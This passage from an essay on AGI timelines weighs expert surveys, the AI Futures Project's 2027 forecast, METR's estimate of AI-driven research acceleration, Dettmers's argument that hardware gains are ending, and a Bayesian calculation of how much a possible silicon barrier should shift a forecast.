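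The last two rows of the table show how much the wording of a question affects the answers. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation. The two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. AI Impacts put the questions to different participants, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so few people had a chance to notice the conflict. The dates were also one to five decades sooner than those in the previous survey, conducted only 14 months before.

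None of these forecasts needs an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. The AI Futures Project uses human workers only as the standard that AI has to reach. Some survey respondents may think about the brain when they answer, but they aren't asked to. A new estimate of how much computation a neuron does would therefore directly change Cotra's date but barely affect most of the others.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported a survey about the route to AGI rather than its date. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, says that 76% of 475 AI researchers considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. This opinion is about whether new methods must be discovered, so someone could share it and still expect a new algorithm to produce AGI on the same chips in 2030. It is also unclear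 whether the respondents would count the large-scale reinforcement learning of the past two years as scaling or as a new approach.

### The case for 2027 and the record of past forecasts

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which is narrower than AGI. It is reached roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. All six authors expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Such a system could speed up work on everything else.

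Lifland and colleagues' largest single reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. They then extended several trends, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

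Outsiders can't check the evidence well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of notes, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit later, which would weaken the case for a speed-up that feeds on itself. But the simplest extrapolation still gives the end of 2027, even though it assumes no further acceleration.

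Forecasts of this kind also depend on how the author defines the milestone. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had reduced the length of task it would need to complete from three years of human work to one. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, as he assumed, this change alone brings the date forward by log₂3 × 4, or about six months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had concluded that it was unclear whether any finite length of task was the right requirement.

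AI has recently beaten most of the cautious forecasters' predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Todd's own forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 was 32%, which was higher than most, but the best score had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd reports that AI solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes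 problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

These misses are a good reason to move LEAP's 2050 date earlier, but they don't show how much earlier. Todd scored mainly test results and revenue, where progress was fast. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now, and forecasting AGI is more like forecasting those effects than forecasting results on a mathematics test. Heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

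### Dettmers's argument that hardware gains are ending

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, whose high estimate of the brain's computing power came up earlier, argues that physical limits will stop AI well short of AGI. Computers have to move data as well as calculate, and moving it takes more resources as memories get larger. He argues that GPUs stopped improving in any general way around 2018, and that engineers have since relied on one-time improvements, such as using shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 can double the speed each time, but a number can't have less than one bit. He expected better ways of connecting chips to run out soon too. Because steady progress in AI has needed exponentially growing resources, he gave scaling perhaps another year or two.

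His definition of AGI includes physical work, for which robots would also need expensive training data, so his target is harder to reach than AGI as defined here. In a separate forum comment, tim_dettmers wrote that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation because it would overheat. This would matter for a brain-sized machine, but a data centre can spread its chips over a large building, although it then has to move data further.

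The record of recent chips partly supports Dettmers. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 300 watts, and the B200 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ on 1,000 watts. Computation per watt rose about sixfold over about seven years, or 1.3-fold per year. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Rubin, the successor to the B200's generation. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin runs trained models five times as fast with 4-bit numbers, but it has only 1.6 times as many transistors and reads memory 2.8 times as fast. Much of the gain comes from specialised design, as Dettmers would expect, but chips are still getting better. One reader of his post objected that he had left out analogue hardware such as memristors, which can store a number and multiply by it in the same place.

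Even if chips stopped improving today, progress in AI would probably slow rather than stop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms at least threefold. Multiplied together, these give the growth in "effective compute", the amount of old-fashioned computation that would achieve the same result. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute than today's models:

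| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25-fold | 2.9 |
| Spending and algorithms | 7.5-fold | 3.4 |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| Algorithms only, at a slower rate | 1.9-fold | 11 |

Patel and Han (2026) estimated the slower rate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined factor of 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year. But their largest experiments used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶, and some improvements work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design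 that is 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

Dettmers could also cite this dependence on scale in reply. If companies find better algorithms partly because they keep getting more computing power, the rows of the table aren't independent, and algorithms would improve more slowly once hardware stopped improving. Kaplan, too, regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments use so much of it. But he thinks that with continued progress a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, bigger runs are probably not the only way forward.

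Measures of capability showed no slowdown in the year after Dettmers wrote. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale, and Anthropic has its own version. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, lists the scores that Anthropic published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 eight months later, an increase of about 16 points a year. Between June and November 2026, the best released Claude model went from 169.9 to 179.4, or about 23 points a year, and an unreleased model scored 186.3.

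Pretraining loss, which Dettmers's argument concerns more directly, also improved faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Capability scores did not speed up by nearly as much, so forecasts shouldn't use the sevenfold figure directly. The year or two Dettmers gave isn't over yet, and no score on the index marks the point where a model becomes an AGI. Still, his argument so far seems a better reason to expect higher costs than to expect AI to stop improving.

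### How much a possible barrier should change a forecast

The differences between brains and computers matter to a forecast mainly through the chance that one of them is a barrier, meaning that no digital chip will ever do the full range of human cognitive work at an affordable cost. Suppose that someone began with a 20% credence in such a barrier. They think that AI results as good as the present ones had a 90% chance of happening without a barrier and a 30% chance with one. All these numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the credence in a barrier should fall to about 8%:

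0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 0.077

Suppose also that this person gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if there is no barrier, and no chance if there is one. Their overall forecast rises from 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% to 0.923 × 0.6 = 55%. So results that are three times as likely without a barrier as with one raise the forecast by only seven percentage points. The next table varies the first two inputs and holds the 90% and the 60% fixed.

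| Initial credence in a barrier | Chance of the results with a barrier | Credence afterwards | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 8% | 48% | 55% |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 57% | 59% |
| 50% | 30% | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 20% | 80% | 18% | 48% | 49% |
| 20% | 9% | 2% | 48% | 59% |

Lowering the credence in a barrier can't raise the forecast above 60%, even if someone proves that there is no barrier. Someone who already doubted the barrier would learn little from such a proof. The remaining uncertainty is about discovery and timing, and the same AI results bear on that too. If they also raised the chance of AGI by 2035, assuming no barrier, from 60% to 75%, the forecast would rise from 48% to 69%. Only seven of those 21 points would come from the lower credence in a barrier.

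The 30% is the hardest number to choose. It should be low only if a believer in the barrier would have expected AI to fail at the tasks it now does. A believer who predicted that no chip could find an original proof should now be much less confident in the barrier. One who expected chips to do well at mathematics but never to learn a job over several months has seen much less evidence against their view. Ten test results should also not be treated as ten separate pieces of evidence, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others for the same reasons.

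### Human-like AGI, and delays that aren't barriers

These calculations give different results for human-like AGI, which has to work as the brain does. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI is not feasible on digital hardware, but her conclusion allows for chips with a powerful but alien intelligence, so someone who agrees with her might have given present results an 80% chance. If that person began with a 50% credence in a barrier to human-like AGI, it should fall only to 47%. If the chance of human-like AGI by 2035 is 30% without a barrier, the forecast rises from 15% to 16%. A faithful emulation of a worm would be much better evidence here than another proved theorem, although it would hardly affect a forecast of when AI could do office work.

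Many supposed barriers may also turn out to be delays. If the brain's advantages only slow AGI down, its chance of arriving by 2035 in the bad case might be 20% instead of zero. With the original credences, the forecast would then go from 52% to 57%. By 2060 the chance might be 90% in the good case and 70% in the bad one, which would move the forecast from 86% to 88%. If the bad case were a true barrier, the 2060 forecast would go from 72% to 83%. Whether the limits of silicon delay AGI or rule it out therefore matters most for long-range forecasts.

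The length of a delay depends on how far behind the chips are and on what can still improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, engineers would make up a thousandfold disadvantage in five years and a millionfold one in ten. But if intelligence required simulating the brain's metabolism, it would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, ten billion times Carlsmith's central estimate. Better algorithms might not help, because they couldn't leave out the metabolic detail. If only hardware improved, at 1.5-fold a year, closing the gap would take 57 years. If Dettmers is right that hardware improvement is nearly over, the gap would never close.
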